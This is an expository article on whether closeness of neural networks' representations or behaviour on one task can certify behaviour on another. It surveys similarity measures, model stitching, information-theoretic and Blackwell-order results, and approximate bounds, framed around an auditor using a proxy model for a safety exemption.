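# Whether representation similarity on one task certifies model behaviour on another task

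## What do closeness of representations and closeness of behaviour mean?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Two networks can be alike in these numbers, which is representational similarity, or in the answers they give, which is functional similarity. Most work on either kind aims to understand or improve deep learning systems, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Both kinds also matter to anyone who has to vouch for a model.

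Suppose an auditor finds that two language models are equally good at flagging abusive messages. One of them has also passed many tests on another task, spotting requests for help with a crime, and she wants to apply that result to the model that hasn't been tested on it. The target model is the one she wants to make a claim about, and the proxy is the one she examines in its place. She needs to know whether closeness on abusive messages can certify anything about behaviour on criminal requests. To certify means to guarantee a stated bound on behaviour under stated assumptions.

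Regulation already allows this kind of reasoning. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but they can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists comparable benchmark performance among the grounds for that judgement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that "similarly safe" status can also exempt a company from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

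### Representations, heads and two kinds of closeness

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it. A layer's activations, one number per artificial neuron, form a vector that is the model's representation of the input at that layer. If the layer has 500 neurons, each input becomes a point in a 500-dimensional feature space. Here, a task is a question that has an answer for every input, such as which animal is in a picture or whether a message is abusive. Training on a task moves the points in feature space, and the resulting space is the task's learned feature space. The encoder is the part of the model that produces the representation, and the head is the part that turns the representation into an answer.

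Two inputs can be close inside one model. For example, a network that names animals may give photographs of two different spaniels almost the same representation. Two models can also be close to each other. Two networks trained separately may both place the spaniels close together, with the terriers nearby and the lorries far away, even though the two networks' coordinates are unrelated.

The auditor wants to know how close two models are, but can't find out by subtracting one model's vectors from the other's. The seventh neuron of one network has no particular connection with the seventh neuron of the other, and the two layers may differ in size. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) instead derived closeness between models from closeness between inputs. They measured how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then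 compared the two tables of similarities.

### Measures of representational similarity

To measure how similar two representations are, researchers must decide which differences to ignore. Most ignore the order of the neurons, and many also ignore rotations of the whole feature space. Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring rotations would be wrong for word representations whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

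In the formulas below, X and Y hold the two models' representations of the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each column is centred to have a mean of zero, which removes any constant shift. The symbol ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

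The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, with similarity measured by the dot product. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either space leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a space in one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, and proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for any two full-rank representations once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The drawback is that the score is sensitive to many simple transformations, which Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) examined in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity*.

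Linear CKA can also be interpreted more directly in terms of tasks. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider assigning random target values to the inputs and fitting the best linear readout of those values from each model, with a penalty on large weights. They show that the agreement between the two readouts, averaged over many random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA. A high score therefore means that the two models support similar linear readouts on average across these artificial tasks, which need not resemble the task an auditor has in mind.

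Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008. For each model one computes the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives n(n−1)/2 numbers, and then correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d(X),\,d(Y)\big).$$

Here d(X) is the list of pairwise distances in the first model. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, uses the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. With Euclidean distances, the score stays the same if the representations are rotated, reflected, shifted, uniformly scaled, or changed in any other way that preserves the order of the distances. Other distance measures make the score invariant to different changes.

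The Procrustes distance measures what remains after one has turned one cloud of points to fit the other as well as possible:

$$P(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F ,$$

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections. If the layers differ in width, one pads the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Many researchers first scale both clouds to unit size, so that overall scale drops out as well. The distance then runs from 0 for a perfect fit to √2.

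Linear regression allows a much freer fit. One predicts the second model's vectors from the first model's with the best matrix B and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^{2}(X\to Y)=1-\frac{\min_{B}\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^{2}}.$$

Any invertible linear transformation of X leaves this score unchanged, because B can undo it. For Y, only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged. The score is asymmetric, since X may predict Y well while Y predicts X badly.

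Suppose, for example, that three toy models process the same four pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Model A has two neurons. One takes the value +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other takes +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Model B is identical except that the values of its shape neuron are ten times as large. Model C has the same colour neuron, but its shape neuron is always zero.

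| Measure | A and B (shape stretched) | A and C (shape missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes distance at unit size (lower is closer) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| R², A predicting the other model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R², the other model predicting A | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A head can recover the shape from model B by dividing by ten, but no head can recover it from model C. Linear CKA hardly separates the two cases, because it weights each direction by its variance and the stretched shape axis in B outweighs the colour axis. Regression separates them, but only when it predicts A from the other model. C accounts for half of the variance in A, while A predicts C perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) therefore scores similarity by the lower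 of the two regression results, so that a model does not count as similar to another just because it contains everything the other encodes.

### Measures of behaviour

Answers are easier to compare than representations, because the label "abusive" means the same thing in both models. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, or the share on which they differ, called the disagreement rate. A stricter method is to compare the scores behind the answers. If one model gives "abusive" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99, both give the same answer but with very different scores. Researchers measure this gap with the average difference between the score vectors, or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

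Accuracy is a weaker basis for comparison, although benchmark tables contain little else. In the following test of ten yes-or-no questions, each model answers eight correctly.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| First model | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
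| Second model | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

Both rows show 80 per cent accuracy, but the models disagree on items 3, 5, 8 and 9. In general, two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on at least |e₁−e₂| of the items and at most e₁+e₂ of them (or all of them, if that sum exceeds 1). Two models with 80 per cent accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of the items. At 99 per cent accuracy, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent, but those few items may be the ones an auditor cares about. For the same reason, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses differences in accuracy for one test and differences in individual outputs for another.

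Probing and stitching fall between comparing models' representations and comparing their answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's representations to predict some property. For example, Almudévar and Ortega froze image encoders trained to sort pictures into 100 classes, then trained a new linear head to sort the same pictures into 20 broader groups. Usable information is the information about an answer that predictors of a stated, limited kind can extract. Probe accuracy is evidence that a representation contains such information, but not that the model's own head uses it, so two models with equal probe accuracy can still behave differently.

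Stitching directly tests whether two models are compatible. One cuts both networks at a chosen layer, runs an input through the encoder of the first, passes the vector through a small map and feeds the result to the head of the second. The map is usually linear; for networks that process images by convolution, it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies one linear map at every position in the image. One trains only the map, using either the correct labels or the second model's outputs. The score compares the hybrid's accuracy with the second model's. If the hybrid reaches 72 per cent and the second model alone reaches 80, the ratio is 0.9. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls this compatibility "matchability" and notes that restricting the kinds of map reveals how each representation organises its information.

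Like regression, stitching has a direction. The vectors that enter a layer can always be stitched into the part of the network after it, because the layer itself can serve as the map. But if the layer discards information, no map can recover its input from its output. Almudévar and Ortega therefore call two representations functionally similar only if each stitches well into the other.

Successful stitching can also mislead. A map trained only to produce right answers may send the first model's vectors to regions of the second model's feature space far from any it normally uses, and the head may still produce right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that this kind of stitching fails basic checks, such as identifying the corresponding layers of two networks with the same architecture. The alternative is direct matching, which trains the map to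 reproduce the second model's vectors. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises a different objection, which again concerns closeness between inputs. Even when every stitched answer is right, the two models can differ in which inputs they treat as interchangeable.

### Guarantees, correlations and single checks

An auditor can have three quite different grounds for a claim about a target model, and the word "similar" tends to blur them.

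A guarantee is an if-then statement that holds without exception when its assumptions are met. For example, Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their best linear readouts must also be small. This average is taken over a range of tasks, so the difference on a particular task can be much larger. Almudévar and Ortega proved other guarantees, including that similarity on a finer task implies similarity on a coarser one. Their strict definitions concern what the best possible heads could extract, so two models can satisfy them and still give different answers through their actual heads.

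A correlation describes a tendency across many pairs of models. For the two *ReSi* tests on accuracy and outputs, Klabunde and colleagues train ten models on each dataset, differing only in random seed, and test whether the pairs with more similar representations, out of 45, also differ less in behaviour. A strong correlation is a reason to expect similar behaviour from another pair with similar representations, but it does not show how far that pair may stray from the trend. This matters because a target model and its proxy are a single pair. A correlation between seeds of one architecture also may not hold for models of different sizes or from different companies.

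A single successful check shows only that two models agreed on one task and one set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that models tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data. If the auditor draws 300 messages at random from one source and the two models agree on all of them, she can state with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on no more than about 1 per cent of messages from that source. This figure does not apply to messages from a different source, and it is not evidence about a different question unless something about the two tasks links their answers.

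## When does closeness on one task imply closeness on another?

The simplest link between two tasks is that the answer to one determines the answer to the other. A photograph of a spaniel is always a photograph of a dog, so breed determines species, but species does not determine breed. Breed is therefore the finer task and species the coarser one. Closeness on the finer task implies closeness on the coarser one, but the reverse does not hold in general.

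### Inputs that a model may merge

Write φ_A(x) for the features that a network trained on task A computes for the input x, and suppose that the answer to task B is some function g of those features:

$$B(x)=g(\varphi_A(x)).$$

If two inputs have the same task A features, applying g to both gives the same result, so they must have the same answer on B. The argument fails when the tasks are swapped. A network that classifies species can give spaniels and terriers identical features and still be perfect at its own task, but no function could recover the breed from those features, because a function gives only one output for each input.

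The condition concerns features, which may hold more information than task A requires. For example, a network trained only to name breeds may also record the background of the photograph. Whether it does depends on the network, so we cannot deduce it from the task. The tasks themselves can guarantee only a link between their answers.

Suppose there are only eight kinds of photograph, all equally common. Each shows one of four breeds (spaniel, terrier, Siamese cat or Persian cat) on one of two backgrounds (grass or a sofa). Model P's representation records the breed and the background, Q's records only the breed, and R's records only the species. Two models match on a task if their representations carry the same information about the task's answer.

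| Pair of models | Breed | Species | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | match | match | differ |
| P and R | differ | match | differ |
| Q and R | differ | match | match (neither records it) |

Breed and species are nested tasks, because breed determines species. P and Q match on both breed and species, but the other two pairs match only on species. Breed and background are unordered, because neither determines the other. P and Q match on breed but differ on background, and Q and R match on background but differ on breed. Q and R match on background because neither records it, but a fourth model that recorded species and background would match P on background because both record it, and would still differ from P on breed.

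The auditor's two tasks are also unordered, because an insult need not ask for help with a crime and a request for such help can be polite. If she had instead compared the two models on sorting messages into a dozen categories, including requests for help with a crime, the task she cares about would be a coarser version of the one she tested.

Whether one task is coarser than another also depends on which inputs can occur. Suppose every spaniel and Siamese in a collection sits on grass, and every terrier and Persian on a sofa. Then breed determines background, so P and Q match on background too. If the collection also included a spaniel on a sofa, breed would no longer determine background.

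### Similarity as zero conditional information

Real representations often leave an answer uncertain, so a definition of matching has to cover probabilities. Almudévar and Ortega base theirs on conditional mutual information. For two representations Z₁ and Z₂ and a task with answer Y, it is

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1)-H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2).$$

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Y, measured in bits. The difference is the number of bits about the answer that someone who already has Z₁ would gain, on average, by also seeing Z₂. The two representations are functionally similar on the task if this gain is zero in both directions:

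$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0.$$

R's representation of a dog leaves two equally likely breeds, which is one bit of uncertainty. Q's representation removes that uncertainty, so the gain from Q given R is one bit, while the gain from R given Q is zero. Q and R are therefore not functionally similar on breed, although both gains are zero on species.

The proof that similarity carries over to coarser tasks takes two steps. Let Y′ = g(Y) be the coarser answer. If both gains are zero, the probabilities of the fine answers are the same whether one sees the first representation, the second or both:

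$$P(Y=y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=P(Y=y\mid Z_1)=P(Y=y\mid Z_2)\quad\text{for every fine answer } y.$$

The probability of a coarse answer is the sum of the probabilities of the fine answers that fall under it:

$$P(Y'=y'\mid Z)=\sum_{y:\,g(y)=y'}P(Y=y\mid Z).$$

Each probability for Y′ is a sum of probabilities for the finer labels, so two representations that agree on the finer labels also agree on Y′. If both imply a 0.6 chance of a spaniel and a 0.3 chance of a terrier, both must imply a 0.9 chance of a dog. Agreement on the coarser task doesn't imply agreement on the finer one, because another representation could reach 0.9 from 0.2 for a spaniel and 0.7 for a terrier.

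Reproducing the input X is the finest possible task, because every question with a definite answer for each input is a function of X. Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as functional similarity on this task, which requires both I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) and I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) to be zero. Their theorem implies that representationally similar models are functionally similar on every task whose answer the input determines. In the example, reproducing the photograph means stating both the breed and the background. P and Q match on breed and species but not on this task, because P's representation contains one bit of information about the photograph that Q's lacks.

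This definition does not depend on how a representation arranges its information, so it can disagree sharply with geometric scores. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, models A and B are representationally similar under this definition and A and C are not, yet linear CKA gave both pairs almost the same score. A CKA score therefore does not show whether a pair of models meets the theorem's condition.

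The theorem also assumes exact equality. It further assumes that heads can extract everything a representation contains, though Almudévar and Ortega prove a counterpart for limited predictors.

### Why one successful stitch shows only one direction

Almudévar and Ortega call Z₁ perfectly stitchable into Z₂ if some map lets the second model's head do as well on the first model's vectors as on the second model's own. They measure performance by cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the head gives the right answer a low probability.

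Suppose the task is to identify the breed, and Q is stitched into R. R's best head can only give each of the two possible breeds a probability of one half. A map that turns Q's "spaniel" and "terrier" into R's "dog" lets that head do exactly as well as before, so the stitch is perfect. When R is stitched into Q, the map receives only "dog" and has to produce a vector for Q's head. That head is right every time on Q's own vectors, but with the stitched vectors it can be right for at most half of the photographs. An auditor who tried only the first stitch might conclude that Q and R are alike on breed, although R's vectors do not distinguish spaniels from terriers. That stitch shows only that Q carries at least the information that R's head can use.

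Almudévar and Ortega state this as a theorem. They claim that if the second model's head is the best possible one for its representation, Z₁ can be stitched perfectly into Z₂ exactly when Z₂ contains no information about the answer that Z₁ lacks. Functional similarity would then be equivalent to perfect stitching in both directions.

One direction of this equivalence holds. If Z₂ has no information about the task that Z₁ lacks, one can sample a substitute for Z₂ from its distribution given Z₁. The head performs as well on these substitutes as on the originals, so a map that always picks the best substitute for each Z₁ performs at least as well.

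The other half needs an extra condition, because the step in the proof from "the stitched loss is no higher" to "the second representation adds no information" can fail. For example, two models might each mistake the species in one photograph out of ten, with unrelated mistakes. Each can be stitched into the other's head without raising the loss, because their error rates are the same. Yet each adds about 0.21 bits of information about the species to the other, since they are right almost 99 per cent of the time when they agree, whereas either alone is right 90 per cent of the time. The step is valid if the representation being stitched into fully determines the answer, since the other must then determine it too.

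This matters to an auditor because real models make mistakes. The two models in this example pass the stitching test in both directions but disagree on 18 per cent of photographs.

Training the map introduces another source of error. As described earlier, a map trained only on final outputs can make the test too lenient. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that a map trained to copy the second model's vectors can make the test too strict, because the test then counts differences that don't affect what the later layers compute. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the hybrid to match the second model's internal states from the stitching layer up to the layer before the output.

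### What a family of tasks requires

Audits usually cover several tasks at once. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, work out which distinctions a representation must preserve to serve a whole family of tasks. They treat two inputs as equivalent if every task h in the family 𝓗 gives them the same answer:

$$x\sim_{\mathcal H}x' \iff h(x)=h(x')\ \text{ for all } h\in\mathcal H.$$

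The task-relevant state of an input, written s*, is the group of inputs equivalent to it. Knowing this group is enough to answer every task in the family, and it is also the minimum information needed to do so. If a representation supports every task and gives two inputs the same vector, then both inputs must have the same answer on every task, so they belong to the same group.

| Family of tasks | Groups to keep apart | Models that can serve the family |
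|---|---|---|
| Species | 2 | P, Q, R |
| Breed | 4 | P, Q |
| Breed and species | 4 | P, Q |
| Background | 2 | P |
| Species and background | 4 | P |
| Breed and background | 8 | P |

The refinement lemma of Meng and colleagues covers what happens when the family grows. If 𝓗₁ is contained in 𝓗₂, the state for the smaller family is a function of the state for the larger one:

$$s^{*}_{\mathcal H_1}=r\circ s^{*}_{\mathcal H_2}.$$

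Adding a task can split groups but never merge them. Adding the species task to the breed task leaves the groups unchanged, because breed already determines species, while adding the background task doubles the number of groups.

An auditor can extend her results to a task she did not test if its answer is a function of the answers to tasks she did test. For example, if two representations both determine the species and the background in a photograph, they also both determine whether it shows a dog on a sofa.

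The impossibility corollary covers the opposite case, where the required state is not a function of what a representation retains. Two inputs then have the same representation but different answers on some task in the family, so no head can be right on both. For example, R represents a spaniel and a terrier identically, but the breed task gives them different answers.

How many errors follow depends on how often such inputs occur. The lowest error rate any head can achieve on a task h, when it sees only the retained state s, is

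$$B_s(h)=\mathbb E\Big[1-\max_y \Pr\big(h(X)=y\mid s(X)\big)\Big].$$

For Q and the background task, this error is 50 per cent when grass and sofas are equally common for every breed. If nine in ten photographs of every breed show grass, a head that always predicts "grass" is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. If no photographs show sofas, the error is zero, so such a test set would not reveal that Q had lost the distinction between grass and sofas.

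Meng and colleagues add a second requirement, which they call coordinate consistency. Suppose Q numbered the breeds from 1 to 4 in some photographs and from 4 to 1 in others, with nothing to mark which numbering applied. Each numbering is reversible, so anyone who knew which one was in use could recover the breed. But a "1" could mean either a spaniel or a Persian, so a head that received only the number could not recover the breed. Meng and colleagues prove that a single head can answer a task exactly if and only if inputs with different answers always give it different vectors. Renumbering every photograph the same way does no harm, because the head can undo it.

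### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell studied a general form of this problem in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He asked when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision problem. An experiment here consists of one probability distribution over results for each possible state of the world. A decision problem specifies the loss from each action in each state.

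Blackwell compared experiments in two ways. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment "more informative" than another if, in every decision problem, anyone using the first could match any set of expected losses achievable with the second. He called it "sufficient" for the other if a random procedure that does not depend on the unknown state could turn its result into one with the same distribution, in every state, as the second experiment's result.

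If one experiment is sufficient for another, it is also more informative, because anyone who has its result can simulate the other experiment and then follow the rule they would have used with the real one. The converse is much harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell proved it only for two possible states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

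A representation is an experiment in this sense. The unknown state is the input, or the answer to a task, and the result is the vector. We can simulate R from Q by replacing each breed with its species, and Q from P by deleting the background. So P is at least as useful as Q for every decision about the photograph, and Q is at least as useful as R.

In *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (2024), Darrin, Formont and colleagues apply the theory to embedding models, which turn texts, images or molecules into vectors. They show that one model can simulate another if and only if its lowest achievable error is no higher than the other's on every classification task. Two models can be equivalent, or only one may be able to simulate the other, but Darrin and colleagues note that generally neither can. For example, neither Q nor a model that records species and background can simulate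 the other, since Q is better on breed and the other model is better on background.

Blackwell's order also carries over to coarser tasks. If one representation is at least as useful as another for every decision about the breed, it is at least as useful for every decision about the species. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the reverse inference can fail. In its example, a state S has three possible values, and the coarser question is whether S equals 2. Two signals, X₁ and X₂, behave like independent coin flips, and S equals 2 exactly when both show 1. By symmetry, the signals are equally useful for the coarser question. X₁ also carries no information about S beyond what it carries about whether S equals 2.

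A representation can carry more information about S and still be worse for a particular task. Rauh and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 if S is 1, the second gives a reward of 1 if S is 2, and neither gives a reward if S is 0. The best strategy has an average reward of 1/2 with X₁ but only 3/8 with X₂. X₂ still leaves less uncertainty about S in bits, because it is better at recognising when S is 0, which brings no reward here.

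Equivalence in Blackwell's order is a weaker condition than zero conditional information. The two models that each misidentified the species in one photograph out of ten are equivalent for every decision about species because their error rates are the same, but each still adds information to the other. *On extractable shared information* (2017) explains that Blackwell equivalence requires only that one variable can be used to produce a stand-in with the same statistical relation to the target as the other variable. The stand-in need not match the other variable on any given input. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) use the term "synergistic" for the extra information available only from seeing both variables together.

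Blackwell's order can therefore show that two models are able to perform equally well, but not that they agree on each input. Zero conditional information is strict enough to show that the two models' best possible heads give the same probabilities on each input.

### Empty matches and actual heads

Q and R match on background because neither carries any information about it. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) points out that, in Blackwell's order, a variable independent of the target ranks below or level with every other variable. All such variables are therefore equivalent. Two models that are both useless at spotting requests for help with a crime would count as perfectly similar on that task. An auditor who relies on a match needs separate evidence that at least one of the models can do the task.

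Two representations can also match on each of two tasks because neither carries any information about them, yet differ on a question that combines the tasks. Consider a model that records only whether a photograph shows one of two pairings, a dog on grass or a cat on a sofa. Its output carries no information about the species or the background alone, because the two pairings differ in both. It therefore matches a blank representation on both tasks. But its output always determines whether the photograph shows one of those pairings, while the blank representation allows only a guess. Matches on separate tasks guarantee a match on the combined question only when both representations determine the answer to each task.

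Models with similar representations can also behave differently because the heads they actually use may not be the best possible ones. P and Q carry the same information about breed, so their best possible heads would agree. But P's actual head might have learned to call every dog on grass a spaniel and every dog on a sofa a terrier. It would then be wrong on half of the dog photographs, while a good head on Q would be right on all of them.

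Two models that give identical answers on the finer task, naming the breed, can still disagree on the coarser one, naming the species. A language model that answers the two questions separately may call the animal in a photograph a spaniel in one reply and a cat in another. The auditor can infer agreement on species from agreement on breed only if each model derives the species from the breed it has named, or if she has checked that each model's two answers are consistent.

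## What remains of the implication when the match is only approximate?

Two separately trained networks almost never carry exactly the same information, so the theorems about exact matches rarely apply to them directly. An auditor can usually show only that a proxy and a target model are close on one task. How much the two can differ on another task depends on the kind of closeness she measured.

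### Distances between features

Suppose each model computes features for task A and for task B. For an input x, a₁(x) and a₂(x) are the two models' A features, after a rotation that makes their coordinates comparable. Their B features, b₁(x) and b₂(x), might simply be the scores they give to each possible answer. Suppose also that a single function g recovers the B features from the A features in both models, with an error of at most r:

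$$\lVert b_i(x)-g(a_i(x))\rVert\le r\quad\text{for } i=1,2.$$

The Lipschitz constant of g, written L, is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two points. One can get from b₁(x) to b₂(x) in three steps, by way of g(a₁(x)) and g(a₂(x)). The steps at either end have a length of at most r, and the middle step is at most L times the distance between a₁(x) and a₂(x). Therefore

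$$\lVert b_1(x)-b_2(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert a_1(x)-a_2(x)\rVert+2r.$$

If L is 3, the distance on A is 0.1 and r is 0.02, the distance on B is at most 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.34.

The bound holds for every input, but it does not always determine whether the two models give the same answer. Suppose B is the task of spotting requests for help with a crime, and each model flags a message when its score passes 0.5. If the proxy scores a message at 0.9, the target model's score must be at least 0.56, so it will flag the message too. If the proxy's score is 0.7, the target model's could be as low as 0.36. The auditor can infer the target model's answer from the proxy's only when the proxy's score is above 0.84 or below 0.16. If she knows only the average distance on A, the same inequality holds for the averages, but an average of 0.1 could include a distance of 10 on one input in every hundred.

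When A's features determine the answer to B, some function g must exist, but its Lipschitz constant L may be very large. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) points out that it can even be infinite. If a model places two messages 0.001 apart and their scores on B are 0 and 1, then L is at least 1,000. Even if L is exactly 1,000, a distance of 0.1 on A only limits the difference on B to 100, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. L also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the A features by ten divides L by ten and leaves the bound unchanged, so an L of 3 means little without the corresponding distances.

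The strongest assumption is that both models share the same g. A single model has only one g, so the bound applies to two inputs that it places close together. Two models may have different functions, g₁ and g₂. If these differ by up to δ on the same features, the bound grows by δ, which may be as large as the whole range of scores. For example, two models could have identical A features while one computes a score of s on B and the other 1 − s. The distance on A is zero and each model's own function fits perfectly, but a message can score 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other. The auditor can't find δ by studying task A. She would have to run both models on B, where she has no results for the target model.

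Reversing the bound takes a further condition. Suppose g is linear, so that g(a) = Ma for some matrix M. The smallest singular value of M, written σ_min, is the smallest factor by which M changes the length of any vector, and L is the largest. Then

$$\lVert a_1(x)-a_2(x)\rVert\le\frac{\lVert b_1(x)-b_2(x)\rVert+2r}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

With a distance of 0.1 on B and the same r, the distance on A is at most 0.28 if σ_min is 0.5, but it could be as much as 14 if σ_min is 0.01. There is no bound if σ_min is zero, which happens when task A is to identify the breed in a photograph, task B is to identify the species, and the B features are the same for all dogs.

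### Small losses of information

The conditional information that Almudévar and Ortega use to define a match needs neither aligned coordinates nor a shared g. Their theorem covers a gap of exactly zero, but the chain rule for information extends it to small gaps. If Y′ = g(Y) is a coarser version of the task Y, then

$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_2;Y'\mid Z_1)+I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1,Y').$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the gap on the coarser task is never larger than the gap on the finer one. This limits the number of bits in the gap but does not determine what share of the coarser task those bits represent.

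Suppose there are 100 equally common categories of message, one of which is requests for help with a crime. One model's representation records every category exactly. Another model has codes for only the other 99 categories. It gives each of those the correct code and scatters the crime requests evenly over all 99. Whichever code appears, there is a 99 per cent chance that the message belongs to that category and a 1 per cent chance that it is a crime request. In nats, which are units of entropy based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits each, the remaining uncertainty is

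$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.056.$$

The total uncertainty about the category was ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the scattering removed only 1.2 per cent of the model's information, and its best head still gets the category right 99 per cent of the time. Yet the codes carry no information about whether a message is a crime request, because the chance is 1 per cent for every code, the same as it was before seeing the code. The loss is small in total because resolving that yes-or-no question takes only 0.056 nats.

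An auditor could ask for a smaller gap, but it would have to be very small. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that if the gap is ε nats, seeing the other representation as well changes the probability of any group of answers by at most √(ε/2) on average. For 0.056 nats the limit is 0.17, which is far too loose for a category that makes up 1 per cent of messages. To lower the limit to 0.001, she would have to show that the gap is at most 0.000002 nats.

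### Information that a limited head can use

These information bounds assume that a head can extract everything a representation contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the case of an encrypted message, which may contain full information about an opponent's plans and still be useless to anyone who can't break the code. The theory therefore fixes a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, such as all linear heads, and measures how much the best of them gains from the representation:

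$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

The expression inside each average is the cross-entropy loss, and ∅ means the predictor receives no input. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With suitable restrictions on 𝒱, it becomes R², the share of variance explained.

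The chain-rule argument relied on the rule that processing a representation cannot add information to it. Usable information does not follow this rule, because processing can make existing information easier to use. For example, *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that learning from text embeddings is easier than learning from counts of short word sequences. Meng and colleagues construct an extreme case from two independent coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. One representation keeps both flips, and the other keeps only whether they differ. Suppose the head can only classify points by which side of a straight line they fall on, and the task is to tell whether the flips differ. The best such head makes no errors with the second representation, but is wrong a quarter of the time with the one that keeps both flips.

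That question is a coarser version of the task of naming both flips. The representation with both flips is better at the finer task and worse at the coarser one, so the one-way implication can fail for limited heads. A head that named both flips and then compared them could solve the coarser task, but it is not in the permitted family. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require 𝒱 to be closed under the coarsening g, which means that if a head for the finer task is permitted, the same head followed by g must be too.

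With this condition they claim that functional similarity carries over to coarser tasks even for limited predictors. They measure the usable information that Z₂ adds to Z₁ by stitching. With h₂ as the second model's head and s as the trained map,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \inf_{s}\,\mathrm{loss}(h_2\circ s,\,Z_1)-\mathrm{loss}(h_2,\,Z_2)\Big).$$

Two representations match if this quantity is zero in both directions. Each predictor in this definition uses only one representation, so the definition compares two average losses regardless of which inputs produced them.

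We can test the claim on the four breeds of cat and dog. Models S and D each name the right breed for 80 per cent of photographs. S only confuses breeds of the same species, such as spaniels and terriers, while D only confuses breeds of different species. Suppose the permitted heads give the named breed a probability of 0.8 and divide the remaining 0.2 equally among the other three. A map that sends each model's vector for a breed to the other model's vector for the same breed then stitches perfectly in both directions. For the coarser task, we add the probabilities of the two breeds in each species.

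| | Model S | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on breed | 80% | 80% |
| Loss on breed (nats) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy on species | 100% | 80% |
| Loss on species (nats) | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The two models match on breed and differ on species, which contradicts the claim unless they violate one of its assumptions. In their appendix proof, Almudévar and Ortega assume that the family is closed under g, that some map achieves the lowest stitched loss, and that the head is "Bayes-optimal". The example meets the first two assumptions, and it meets the third if "Bayes-optimal" means the best head in the permitted family.

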